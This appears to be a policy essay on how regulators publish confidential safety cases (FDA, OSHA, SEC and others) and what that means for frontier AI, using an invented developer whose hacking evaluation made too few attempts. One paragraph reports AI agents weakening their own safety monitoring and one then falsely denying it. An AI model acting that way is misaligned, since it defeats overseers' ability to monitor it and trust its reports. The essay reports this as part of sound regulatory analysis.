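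Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated phase two, found that participants' most consistent request was for clearer regulatory guidance. According to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), the Airlock now has £1.2 million a year until 2029, partly to turn its findings into guidance. MHRA's *AI Airlock* page reports that the findings also went to a national commission on AI in healthcare.

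The agency has at least become faster at publishing. The pilot report came out about seven months after testing ended. In phase two, testing and analysis finished in April and May 2026, the programme report came out on 9 June, and the firms' reports followed on 17 July.

### Other regulators' formats

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also runs a sandbox and publishes exit reports that name the participants. One from 2020 covers Onfido, a company that checks people's identities by comparing their faces with their documents. Onfido used the sandbox to work on bias in its face matching. The reports include the office's interpretation of the law on the questions a firm brought, which the Airlock's case reports lack. But the office depends on firms volunteering, so it has good reason to leave out whatever they consider sensitive.

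The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau inspects lenders without needing their consent and keeps its examiners' findings confidential. Since 2012 it has published digests called *Supervisory Highlights*, which describe the problems without naming the lenders. The January 2025 edition covered automated credit scoring. Examiners found lenders using models with more than a thousand inputs, and built alternative versions that reduced disparities between groups while predicting about as well. Another lender could learn from this that better versions probably exist and that examiners know how to look for them. The Bureau didn't need the lenders' permission to publish because readers couldn't identify them.

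The FDA has recently gone furthest in publishing confidential cases. When it declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies, and for decades it generally kept these letters confidential. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of them, for products it had since approved. In September it added 89 more, including some for products that were still unapproved, and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. It redacts trade secrets, but the company cannot block publication.

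There is good evidence that these letters contain information the companies wouldn't publish themselves. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (Lurie et al., 2015) compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases covered only 93 of the 687 points in the letters, or about 14%. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. The gap may be smaller for AI safety reports, which are written for engineers rather than investors, but the finding is still a strong reason to want the regulator's version.

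In frontier AI, the company's account of a case is often the only one. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most from May or June. Days later, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

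OpenAI deserves credit for publishing within months and including failures it couldn't explain. No regulator has yet produced anything comparable about a frontier model. But OpenAI chose which cases to describe and how much to say about each. Nobody outside the company has to confirm the facts, and other developers can't learn from the cases what the law requires.

### One invented case in three formats

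Larkfield, an invented developer, checks whether a model can break into computer networks before releasing it. It sets 40 practice tasks, gives the model three attempts at each, and doesn't let it run any code. The model solves 2. Larkfield's policy calls for extra safeguards once a model solves 10, so Larkfield rates the risk as low.

The testers made too few attempts. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt. It will solve the task about 14% of the time with three attempts and about 92% of the time with fifty, and a real attacker can easily make fifty.

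If Larkfield releases the model and the Commission investigates, a named decision might include this passage:

> Larkfield gave its model three attempts per task and did not let it run code. The model solved 2 of 40 tasks. Our evaluators let it run code and gave it [redacted] attempts per task, and it solved 24. Testers could have found this with methods that other developers had already published. Larkfield therefore did not meet the requirement in Article 55 of the AI Act to evaluate its model in line with the state of the art. We fine Larkfield €20 million.

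Another developer's lawyers would learn from this that three attempts without code falls below the legal standard, and that the Commission will judge a test against methods that others have published. The engineers would learn less, because the redaction hides how many attempts the Commission's evaluators used. They might choose ten without knowing whether that is enough.

Now suppose that Larkfield had taken the same test to a sandbox before release, and had agreed to publish the exit report:

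> With three attempts per task, the model solved 2 of 40 tasks. Letting it run code raised the score to 6. Raising the number of attempts to 50 brought the score to 24, and 200 attempts brought it to 25. The extra runs took four days. Larkfield will now keep adding attempts until the score levels off. This report is not an approval to release the model.

An engineer could use this the same day. It shows which change made the difference, roughly how much effort it took, and when to stop. It doesn't establish whether the original test was illegal, so a company reluctant to spend the four days could ignore it. If Larkfield had refused publication, nobody outside the sandbox would have read it.

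The regulator could also put the case in an anonymised digest:

> We reviewed three developers' tests for hacking ability. Two had underestimated their models because the testers stopped too early. Developers should give a model the tools an attacker would have, and keep adding attempts until the score stops rising.

The digest has the least detail, but it is the only version that shows the mistake is common. That makes it harder for a developer to dismiss the case as Larkfield's carelessness. The regulator can also publish the digest without Larkfield's consent and without waiting for a legal finding.

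The exit report is the best of the three for spreading safety practice. If Larkfield refused, adding the scores and the number of attempts to the digest could keep most of its value, since those figures don't identify anyone by themselves. A regulator that had also reached a decision could publish the digest first and the decision when it was ready.

### Reasons to keep a case confidential

Trade secrets have the most careful legal protection of any reason for confidentiality, but a safety lesson can usually be published without revealing them. The exit report can leave out Larkfield's weights and training methods, which are valuable secrets. Larkfield might object that rivals would benefit from its four days of testing for free. They would, and sharing that benefit is the purpose of publishing. More often, firms probably want confidentiality to avoid embarrassment, as the Philips disclaimer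 suggests. Some firms can tolerate embarrassment. TORTUS, for example, took part under its own name in a project that published unflattering figures about its product.

A more serious concern is that firms would volunteer less, or stay away, if every admission ended up in public. Airlock participants valued having a trusted space to talk to the regulator, and the outside experts on its committees signed confidentiality agreements. The AI Act gives sandbox firms some reason to be open, because they can't be fined under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but it doesn't similarly protect them from bad publicity.

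The FDA could publish its letters without much risk of making companies less candid, because a company that wants to sell a drug has to apply anyway. The AI Office can also compel answers, but it has to know what to ask. Companies would probably be somewhat less candid with it if it published everything with names attached.

One compromise is to publish cases without identifying details, as NASA has done since 1976 with confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers. People have kept reporting, so candour seems to depend more on keeping the reporter anonymous than on keeping the lesson private. But there are far fewer frontier developers than pilots, so readers could often guess which developer a case involved, especially if its model had just been in the news. The regulator can make guessing harder by combining several cases or waiting a few months, though other developers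 may keep making the same mistake during the delay.

The risk of helping attackers is the best reason for withholding details, but it applies to only a small part of most cases. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that Larkfield should have allowed fifty attempts, but far more from the exact prompts and tools that got the model to break into 24 networks. The regulator could publish the test design and share the prompts and tools only with other frontier developers, over a secure channel.

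Similarly, security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the manufacturer first and publish the details later, often after 90 days, to allow time for a fix. This would work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can add safeguards for every user at once. If anyone can download the model, no fix will reach every copy, and the regulator may have to withhold the working method for good.

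## Whether other firms change their practice

Suppose the regulator publishes the digest based on Larkfield's case, which advises developers to keep adding attempts until a model's score stops rising. A rival developer has been making five attempts per task. It might change its practice because its engineers learn from the digest that five is too few, or because its lawyers worry that the regulator will investigate it next. It might also change because a bank that uses its models, or its own staff, auditor or insurer, starts asking how it tests them.

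A published case can lead other firms to change their practice through learning, fear or outside pressure, and a regulator needs to know which of these it's relying on. Engineers can learn from an anonymous case if it has enough technical detail. Fear works only if firms believe they could be punished, and the technical details hardly matter. Outsiders can press a firm only if they know what to ask it, and they'll press hardest if they have seen another firm named.

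A study that finds only that other firms improved can't tell these apart. It has to look at which firms improved and what they changed:

| Channel | Which firms should respond most | What they should change |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Those with the same flaw that hadn't noticed it | The practice described in the case, even if nobody would punish them for it |
| Fear | Those that expect the regulator's attention next | Anything the regulator might punish |
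| Outside pressure | Those whose workers, customers, auditors or insurers have leverage | Whatever those people can see or ask about |

The channels also overlap, since a frightened firm will read the case closely to find out what to fix.

### OSHA's press releases

The best evidence on fear and pressure comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. In May 2009, its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. The releases listed the violations and fines, and went to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA didn't publicize the cutoff, so employers couldn't try to stay just under it.

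That made the cutoff a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but it was more likely to end up in the newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what inspectors found over the next three years at the neighbours of both kinds of workplace, meaning other workplaces in the same sector. The comparison at first covered only neighbours within 5 kilometres.

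Regional offices applied the rule loosely, so some fines above the cutoff produced no release and some below it did. Among the cases with neighbours to compare, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 24 percentage points. Neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than neighbours of those just below it. If the releases caused all of that difference, each one reduced neighbours' violations by about 1.7 per inspection, which Johnson estimates by dividing 0.40 by 0.24. That is a 73% fall from a starting level of 2.3.

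The 73% estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error large enough that the true fall could be as small as a fifth. But compliance almost certainly improved, and it improved for dangerous violations as well as trivial ones. The effect was smaller over a wider area, at about 30% for all neighbours within 50 kilometres. In a 2017 draft of the paper, Johnson found no effect on workplaces in other sectors, however close they were.

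Injuries seem to have fallen too. In the draft, a fine just above the cutoff led to 47% fewer inspections of neighbouring workplaces prompted by a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers. Such accidents are rare, so this estimate is less certain than the one for violations. It still matters a lot, because employers can't reduce deaths just by improving their paperwork.

Johnson's best-known figure is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) gives the numbers behind this estimate. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA made about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and violations there fell by 30%. An earlier study found that an inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by 48%. These numbers give 194 inspections (311 × 30% ÷ 48%),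 and the difference from 210 is presumably due to rounding.

The figure is a rough estimate. The statistical uncertainty in the 30% alone puts it anywhere from about 50 to about 340. It also depends on how many neighbours are counted. The 2017 draft counted only those within 5 kilometres, about 20 inspections per release, and gave a figure of "at least 40". Johnson also compares the effect of publicity on everybody nearby with the effect of an inspection on one workplace, although an inspection might alarm the neighbours too.

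Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with an improvement, and that any effect would probably be short-lived. The cutoff largely addresses the first doubt, because other influences on safety should be about the same on both sides of it. On the second, Johnson found that neighbours were still doing better two to three years later. Foulke's stronger objection was that an employer with a hundred small violations never got a press release, however bad its safety was overall.

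#### Why the neighbours improved

In principle, employers could have learned from the releases. One from April 2009 described a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, that lacked standard guardrails and used flexible cords where it should have had fixed wiring. The local newspaper ran the story the same day. A manager at another plant could have read it and checked for the same problems.

If managers used the release as a checklist, they should have started by fixing the violations it named. Johnson therefore separated later violations of the standards cited in the original case from violations of all other standards. Both fell by 0.22 per inspection. Violations of the cited standards were less common to begin with, so they fell by 25% and the others by 15%, but the estimates are too imprecise to put much weight on that difference. Some managers may have learned from the details in the release,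 but half of the improvement was in violations it hadn't mentioned, which a checklist can't explain.

Johnson thinks fear of inspection, though a more natural explanation, was not the main one. The publicised workplaces already knew what an OSHA inspection was like, yet they also seem to have improved relative to others that OSHA had inspected and fined nearly as much, so the publicity must have added something. This is the weakest of Johnson's arguments, because the improvement is no longer statistically clear when inspections prompted by complaints, referrals and accidents are excluded.

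The evidence for pressure from workers is better. A release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection among neighbours within 10 kilometres where unions were strong, but made no difference where they were weak. Johnson found the same pattern with a second measure of union strength, as releases had no effect in states with "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues. Workers who read that a nearby employer is dangerous may ask for better conditions, demand more pay or leave, and a union strengthens those demands. Non-union employers in the same area may also improve conditions to keep a union out.

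This explanation is plausible but not proven. OSHA's cutoff assigns press releases almost at random, but places with strong unions differ from other places in many ways besides their unions. Unions can also help workers complain to OSHA, and complaints prompt about a fifth of its inspections, so an employer in a union area may have been responding partly to the risk of an inspection.

Customers can apply pressure too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. A former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers said their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine.

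These results are very encouraging for a regulator that wants to deter bad practice, but much less useful for one that wants to teach good practice. Employers already had OSHA's standards in writing and mostly needed a reason to follow them. But a developer that doesn't know how many attempts a hacking test needs won't learn it through deterrence.

### The SEC's comment letters

Companies can learn more from the letters of the SEC, the American securities regulator, than they could from OSHA's press releases. SEC staff review each public company's filings at least once every three years. If something looks inadequate, they write with questions or requests, and the company has to reply. Since 2005 the SEC has published this correspondence after each review ends. Other companies can see what worried the staff and which answer satisfied them, although the correspondence doesn't contain a formal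 decision.

Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, studied the section of the annual report where a company lists its main risks. Companies that had received no letter themselves changed this section more the following year if the SEC had commented on the risk section of the industry leader, a close rival or many companies in the industry. Companies seem to watch the firms they measure themselves against rather than follow every letter the SEC sends.

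The study measured change with a standard score of how similar the wording of each company's risk section was to the previous year's. It also measured how specific each section was by removing language common across the industry or the whole market and keeping what was particular to the company. After the industry leader received a letter, companies that had received none wrote more specifically about themselves. Those that did so were then less likely to receive a letter about their own risk section.

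This looks more like learning than anything in the OSHA study, since the companies changed the section that the SEC had criticised, in the direction it wanted. But they may have done so to avoid a letter of their own, and a 2015 conference abstract of *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* describes the findings as evidence of a "deterrence benefit". Both explanations are probably true, because a company that fears getting a letter has a reason to read its rival's and can learn from it what to change.

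Many companies will rely on advisers to read the letters for them. For example, the law firm Mayer Brown summarised trends in the 2025 letters and advised companies to check their own filings for the issues SEC staff raised most often.

#### Auditors as carriers

An auditor can do more than summarise, because a public company needs its auditor to sign the accounts. Bills, Cating and colleagues studied how this works for goodwill in *The spillover effect of SEC comment letters through audit firms* (2024). When one company buys another for more than its identifiable assets are worth, it records the difference as an asset called goodwill. If the acquired business later loses value, the buyer should write the goodwill down, which is called an impairment. Managers tend to put this off because it reduces reported profits and can hurt the share price.

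Bills and colleagues tested whether companies were more likely to take a write-down if their auditor had other clients that had received an SEC letter about goodwill. They studied companies that had received no such letter that year but probably needed a write-down, because the market valued their assets at less than the accounts did. To separate the auditor's influence from that of publication, the researchers counted only letters that the SEC hadn't yet made public. The sample had 3,926 annual observations from 1,747 companies, and about a third of them included a write-down.

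When the audit firm's exposure to such letters rose by one standard deviation, a write-down became 11.3% more likely, with the chance rising from about 34.5% to 38.4%. The effect was strongest when the letter had gone to a client of the same local office in the same industry, where the same people often work on both audits. It was nearly four times as large as the effect of letters to clients of other offices in other industries, the only other group with a clear effect. Same-office, same-industry letters were rare, though, so the estimate rests on a small part of the sample.

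Clients in the same industry but served by another office showed no effect. If the lesson had been mainly technical, industry specialists across the firm should have been able to use it. The result makes more sense if someone who had just spent weeks answering the SEC's questions went on to the next client and insisted on a write-down.

Letters that were already public had no detectable effect on write-downs at other companies. Of the findings here, this is the hardest to reconcile with the view that publication is enough. Companies did reword their risk sections after reading other companies' letters, but that takes little effort. A write-down reduces reported profits, and companies seem to have taken one only when an auditor pushed for it.

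Bills and colleagues argue that auditors learn from these letters but also want to protect themselves from lawsuits and damage to their reputation. The researchers found the effect only in years when the SEC was paying close attention to goodwill. In other years, auditors would still have known what they had learned about goodwill, so this suggests that they were worried about the SEC. However, there were also far fewer letters in the later years (378 in 2009 and 21 in 2019), which would make any effect harder to detect.

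*You Are Being Targeted* (2025) also raises the possibility that the SEC picks out companies that share an auditor or a director with a company that has received a letter. If it does, an auditor who warns other clients after one letter is simply predicting correctly which companies the SEC will pick.

#### Publication and investors

Publication does seem to affect the companies that receive the letters. The SEC kept the letters private until it changed its policy in 2004, and three accounting researchers, Duro, Heese and Ormazabal, obtained the old ones through freedom-of-information requests. They report on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that share prices responded about 10% more strongly to a company's earnings announcements after a public review, a sign that investors found its accounts more informative. The response did not clearly change after a private review.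 The effect of public review was larger at companies whose big shareholders monitor them closely.

So the same kind of letter had more effect when investors could read it, which is good evidence that outside pressure matters. But this evidence is about the company under review, and doesn't show that investors then question its competitors.

### Copied wording

A sceptic could accept most of this and still argue that firms only learn to write what regulators like to read. After the Larkfield digest, every developer might include a sentence in its safety report about adding attempts until the score stops rising, even if only some of them had changed their tests.

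This objection applies most strongly to the risk-section study. Brown and colleagues found more company-specific language, so companies weren't simply pasting in the industry leader's new paragraph. But a company can describe its own risks in detail without managing them any better. The drop in later SEC letters doesn't settle the matter either, because the SEC staff were also judging the text. The SEC wanted better descriptions of risk, whereas a safety regulator wants risks to be managed better and can use the descriptions only as evidence of that.

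It is also unclear whether risk sections have become more useful to investors. *One Idea To Fix The SEC's Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (Hakki, Nallengara and Ebersole, 2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has questioned whether the current framework works. The risk section was meant to be two or three pages and is now one of the longest parts of a typical annual report. Spillover from comment letters may have had little to do with that growth, but the growth shows that companies can write a great deal about risk without convincing the regulator that it helps.

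The auditor study's finding on write-downs shows a change that is harder to fake, because a company that records one reports lower profits. Bills and colleagues also tested for changes in wording. Companies were more likely to rewrite their goodwill footnotes when another client of the same audit office in the same industry had received a letter. Before comparing the texts, the researchers replaced every figure with the word "NUMBER" so that routine changes in the accounts wouldn't count as new wording. This suited their purpose, but the same method applied to AI safety reports would miss a developer that went from three attempts to fifty, and would pick up one that had merely rewritten the paragraph.

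Paying more tax is another costly change. Bills and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Kubick and others, which found that after the SEC sent companies letters about tax, others in the same industry that hadn't received one also avoided tax less aggressively. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, put the extra tax from nearly 500 affected companies at $3 billion. This is a counterexample to the goodwill result because it suggests that an expensive change can spread through an industry without auditors insisting on it. Perhaps companies feared that the tax authority was reading the letters too, although one of the study's authors said no data suggested the two agencies were working together.

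The objection applies least to the OSHA study, because inspectors checked the workplaces in person and serious accidents seem to have fallen along with violations.

Firms might also fix only what the regulator has shown an interest in and neglect the rest. Duro, Heese and Ormazabal point out that companies could use published letters to work out where the SEC isn't looking. The neighbouring firms in Johnson's study did improve on standards that the release hadn't mentioned, but they were responding to a general threat of bad publicity. Very specific published cases are the best kind for teaching, but they may also be the easiest to comply with narrowly.

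### What carries over to frontier AI

None of these studies involves AI companies, and the most obvious difference is that there are far fewer frontier developers. Johnson's figure of 210 inspections depends on a published case influencing hundreds of neighbours. Suppose a frontier developer has four rivals, and each responds to a published case as strongly as neighbours within 50 kilometres did in the OSHA study. By the same arithmetic, publication would have the effect of 2.5 inspections. That is still a good result for the effort of writing up a case, especially as examining a frontier model takes far longer than inspecting a factory.

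Fear of punishment would also affect AI developers differently from the workplaces OSHA regulates. At OSHA's 2016 rate, an average workplace could expect an inspection about once a century, so news of a large fine at a nearby workplace probably came as a shock. Frontier developers already know that the AI Office is watching them, but not how readily it will punish them, so its first big decision could frighten all of them, while the tenth probably won't. If AI companies watch each other as public companies do, a decision about a market leader will also influence more of them than one about a small developer.

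Rivalry probably helps lessons spread when they are easy to adopt and hinders those that would set a developer back. Larkfield's fix took four days, and a competitor could adopt it without losing much. If a fix delayed a release by three months, a developer that adopted it alone would fall behind those that didn't. It would have a reason to wait, much like a manager facing a goodwill write-down, and a published case might not be enough to persuade it to act.

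AI companies have some intermediaries that could do the auditor's job. METR now has staff or assessors working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator who has seen a flawed test at one company will look for the same flaw at the next, perhaps before any regulator has written about it, and can do so without revealing where the idea came from. The goodwill study suggests that such personal contact can matter more than a public document. But METR has less leverage than an auditor, because a developer can release a model that METR has criticised. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will be closer to the accounting model, particularly if the same few firms audit several developers.

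Pressure from workers could be strong in AI, because frontier researchers are hard to replace and can easily move to a competitor. In the American Economic Association's article *Regulation by shaming* (2020), Johnson also suggested that social media might partly replace unions and local newspapers as a source of pressure, and mentioned Google's employees as an example. However, factory workers who read about missing guardrails were worried about being injured themselves, while a bad test for hacking ability mostly endangers people outside the company. Some researchers care a great deal about those people, but concern for others is a less dependable motive than self-protection. Business customers and insurers may be more dependable where they would bear some of the loss.

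The biggest obstacle is that outsiders can't easily see what a developer does. An OSHA inspector can check a guardrail by looking at it, but a regulator without a developer's test records must rely mostly on the developer's own description. Copied wording is therefore a more serious risk for AI safety than it was for any of the practices above. The regulator should ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as the number of attempts per task, the computing time spent on them and the score after each increase. A developer that had actually followed the Larkfield advice would already have these records.

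There are too few developers to repeat Johnson's study, which compared neighbours in 481 groups, but a regulator could borrow the idea of comparing cited violations with uncited ones. Suppose it knows of two flaws that are about equally common and equally easy to fix, and plans to publish a case about one in January and the other in July. In June, it requests the previous twelve months of test records from every developer. If developers have fixed only the January flaw, they probably learned from the case. If they have fixed both, they probably acted out of a general fear of the regulator, or testing was improving anyway. If they have fixed neither but their safety reports now mention the first, they have copied the wording.

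Holding back the second case for six months makes sense only for flaws that aren't urgent. The regulator would also have to request ordinary records instead of asking about the flaws directly, because those questions would reveal the lesson.

Comparing how developers respond to different forms of publication could also help the regulator decide whether to name firms. If developers changed their tests after reading anonymised digests, which threaten nobody, the regulator could go on publishing without names and keep the firms' cooperation. It would have to name firms if developers changed their tests only after fines that identified the firm.

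## How non-binding guidance comes to bind

Suppose every developer that reads the Larkfield digest adds attempts until its scores stop rising. The regulator would call that a success. But one developer may have disagreed with the advice because it thought it could make ten attempts per task and use them to estimate the results of fifty, at a fifth of the cost. Nobody asked for its view before the digest came out. It went along because arguing with its regulator seemed riskier than paying for the extra attempts.

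Administrative lawyers have long objected that guidance lets an agency in effect make law without following the procedure for making it. An agency may issue guidance without public comment because guidance doesn't bind anyone, but firms obey it anyway. Published cases are especially open to this objection because the regulator publishes them hoping that firms outside the case will comply. The more a case changes those firms' practice, the more reason they have to complain that they had no say.

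### Anthony's objection and *Appalachian Power*

Robert Anthony, a law professor at George Mason University, published the best-known version of the objection in the *Duke Law Journal* in 1992. Parrillo counts 193 law review articles that cited it between 2003 and 2017. Anthony restated the objection in *Unlegislated Compulsion* (1998) for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

An agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and Congress lets agencies make binding rules only if they follow a set procedure. An agency that treats a memo as a fixed test for granting permits gets the benefit of a rule without following that procedure. If courts allowed this, Anthony argued, agencies would have little reason to go through notice and comment, and would regulate more, with less information. Lawsuits would rarely stop them, because a firm is reluctant to sue the agency deciding its application.

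In one of Anthony's examples, an official at the Army Corps of Engineers wrote a memo declaring that isolated waters count as "navigable waters" if migratory birds could use them. A landowner who wanted to build on land with such waters therefore needed a federal permit, until a court set the memo aside because the Corps hadn't followed rulemaking procedures. Anthony didn't object to an agency announcing its tentative views, provided that it keeps an open mind and firms have a real chance to change those views.

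A federal appeals court took up the argument in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). Under the Clean Air Act, states issue permits to large sources of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has 45 days to block each one. A 1992 rule told states to add regular monitoring to a permit if the underlying standard had none. In 1998, two EPA officials signed a 19-page guidance document that told states to review the monitoring in most existing standards and make it stricter where it wasn't good enough, even if the standard already required regular tests. Power companies and trade associations sued. One smokestack test could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so switching from yearly to monthly tests would have been a large change.

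The EPA replied that the document wasn't binding, citing a disclaimer in its final paragraph. Judge Raymond Randolph wasn't persuaded, because the EPA had ended all its guidance with the same paragraph since 1991. He wrote of the rest of the document, "It commands, it requires, it orders, it dictates." Under the opinion, guidance is binding in practice if the agency's field staff must follow it, if the agency bases enforcement on it, or if firms have reason to believe they won't get a valid permit without complying. The court set the guidance aside because the EPA had in effect amended its 1992 rule without the required procedure.

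An American regulator that published the Larkfield digest and then based its enforcement on it would risk the same result. A formal decision against Larkfield would be safer, because *Chenery* lets agencies set standards while deciding cases. But Larkfield's rivals would have no more say in that decision than in the digest.

### What Parrillo's interviews found

Anthony believed that agencies often deliberately used guidance to bind people. To investigate, Parrillo interviewed people who write guidance and people who are subject to it between September 2016 and July 2017. Most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Parrillo started with well-connected people at ACUS, which supported the study, and asked each interviewee to suggest others with experience of guidance. These referrals were most extensive for the EPA and the FDA. Of the 135 people interviewed, 48% worked in industry, 26% in agencies,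 and 19% for NGOs and unions. More than half of those outside the agencies had once worked in one.

Four conditions make firms likely to follow guidance. The most powerful is needing the agency's approval in advance, especially when the agency can delay its answer. The general counsel of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline said that if the FDA says "jump", you ask "how high?" Pesticide makers closely follow the EPA's guidance on safety studies until the agency registers their product. After that, they can decline its suggestions, because the EPA can cancel a registration only through a long proceeding.

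A lasting relationship with a regulator that monitors the firm closely has a similar effect. Examiners visit most banks about once a year, and the biggest banks have examiners on site all year. The rules are so complicated that every bank breaks some of them, so each bank wants its examiners to assume its mistakes are honest. One examiner criticised a bank on the basis of an article the examiner had written for the Federal Reserve's magazine. The bank's lawyers thought this was improper, but the bank gave in.

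The other two conditions are that the firm employs compliance staff whose careers depend partly on good relations with the agency, and that enforcement would be damaging to the firm. A firm may follow guidance it could successfully challenge in court if the investigation alone would hurt it.

Guidance would still be flexible if officials readily let firms depart from it, but they often find this difficult. When an agency makes an exception for one firm, competitors complain of favouritism or ask for the same exception. Each request takes staff time, and many agencies also require approval from a senior official who has little time and knows less about the details. A firm can appeal a refusal, but it will have to deal with the same junior official next year, and superiors have reasons to back their staff. Some officials also believe the guidance is right, often because they helped to write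 it. Parrillo considers this the most problematic reason, because an agency that has made up its mind should write a rule.

Parrillo mostly blames institutions, rather than officials' bad faith, for guidance becoming binding in practice. Congress created the permits and penalties, and firms that depend on an agency will follow its advice whether or not the official who wrote it wanted to bind anyone.

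This is a good answer to Anthony's accusation, but not to the objection itself. The digest author's good intentions don't help the developer that preferred ten attempts. Parrillo's account does change the remedy, however. Courts could punish officials for scheming, but if the trouble comes from a shortage of staff and from firms' fear of upsetting their regulator, the agency needs more staff and a safe way for firms to disagree.

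Edward Rubin notes in a 2022 review of the study for Jotwell, where legal scholars review one another's work, that the interviews can't establish how common any of this is. He still finds it convincing when several people with decades of experience call a practice widespread. Other limits seem more serious. Few officials would admit bad faith to a professor, and lawyers who advise firms on regulation have some interest in making regulators sound frightening. Finding more interviewees through well-connected people also tends to miss firms that ignored guidance and never heard from the agency. The study is strong evidence about how the pressure works, but it can't show how much guidance affects firms' conduct.

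### How much pressure frontier developers feel

Neither the AI Act nor the laws in California, New York and Illinois require a frontier developer to get approval before releasing a model, so the strongest of the four conditions is missing. A developer that disagrees with a digest can release its model and argue afterwards, which a drug company can't do. Makers of AI medical devices, however, often do need approval, so they may treat the Airlock reports as requirements despite the disclaimers.

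The EU partly meets the condition of a lasting relationship. The AI Office regularly deals with the same few companies, and those that signed the Act's code of practice, a set of detailed commitments for model providers, send it a report on each of their most capable models. The Act is also vague enough that no developer can be sure it complies fully, so developers, like banks, have reason to look cooperative. But a unit of 36 people can't watch developers as closely as resident examiners watch a large bank. The relationship is even weaker in the United States, where the FTC gets involved when it suspects wrongdoing, and California receives summaries but doesn't send examiners.

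Frontier developers everywhere have safety and policy staff, some of whom would probably welcome an official digest that supported tests they already wanted to run. But Parrillo's interviewees said that large companies' safety departments often knew more about safety than OSHA did and lost patience with its guidance. AI companies likewise know more about their models than any regulator does, so they would quickly lose respect for a digest with a technical mistake.

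The two sides differ most in enforcement. In Europe, the Commission both investigates a company and decides whether to fine it. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million, and can go to court only after the decision. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that its law treats as a large developer.

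The FTC's consumer protection guidance was among the weakest that Parrillo studied. David Vladeck, who used to run that part of the agency, said the FTC had to prove each violation separately and could usually win only against firms that fell below a norm their industry already accepted, which meant guidance couldn't raise the norm. The Larkfield digest is meant to raise norms, so it would probably have little force if it came from the FTC.

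Guidance is therefore more likely to bind in the EU, and the legitimacy objection is more serious there. American developers can more easily ignore a published case, which makes it less useful. They may still follow European cases, because a company that sells the same model everywhere has little reason to test it twice.

### Who speaks for the public

When an agency skips public comment, the people whom regulation should protect may lose more than developers do. Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, made this argument in *Regulatory Beneficiaries and Informal Agency Policymaking* (2007). A regulated firm usually talks to the agency anyway, and can challenge bad guidance if the agency enforces it. The public often can do neither. If guidance is too lenient, firms will gladly follow it, so no enforcement case will test it.

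A consumer group successfully challenged lenient guidance in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987). The FDA had published contamination levels for food and wouldn't take producers to court for staying below them. The appeals court that later decided *Appalachian Power* held that the FDA had bound itself to those levels without letting the public comment.

The AI equivalent would be a digest declaring that fifty attempts per task are always enough. Fifty attempts are usually enough if each has a 5% chance of solving the task, but if each has a 1% chance, at least one will succeed only about 39% of the time. An attacker who made five hundred attempts at that 1% chance would succeed more than 99% of the time. No developer would sue over a standard that saved it money, and a hospital whose network was at risk would probably never hear of the digest.

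The hospital also takes no part in the case that produced the lesson. The Commission is supposed to represent everyone except the developer, but it hears only the developer's arguments, and the developer has the best data. The Commission's panel of independent experts can correct technical errors, but they don't represent the people at risk.

NGOs can't easily fill the gap. Neil Eisner, a former senior lawyer at the Department of Transportation, told Parrillo he had never heard of an NGO joining an individual enforcement case there, though NGOs did take part when the department consulted on new guidance. Parrillo concludes that groups with small budgets should usually have their say when an agency issues guidance, not each time the agency applies it. Publishing cases makes this harder, because the general lesson comes from an individual case that the public couldn't join.

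### What courts do with guidance

An American court can strike down guidance if the agency skipped the required procedure. Levin writes in *Rulemaking and the guidance exemption* that this may be the most frequently litigated issue in federal rulemaking procedure. The Congressional Research Service notes that some judges look at a document's formal legal consequences and others at its practical effects, so an agency can't easily predict the outcome.

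The focus on practical effects also encourages bad guidance. According to Parrillo, judges in fact look mainly for mandatory words such as "shall" and almost never strike guidance down only because officials apply it rigidly. Agencies have learned to avoid those words. Sunstein (2016), in *'Practically Binding'*, adds that an agency can protect itself by being vague or issuing no policy statement. Either would ruin the Larkfield digest. Its advice to "keep adding attempts until the score stops rising" is useful because it is definite, but a cautious agency lawyer would want to replace it with "consider whether more attempts may be appropriate".

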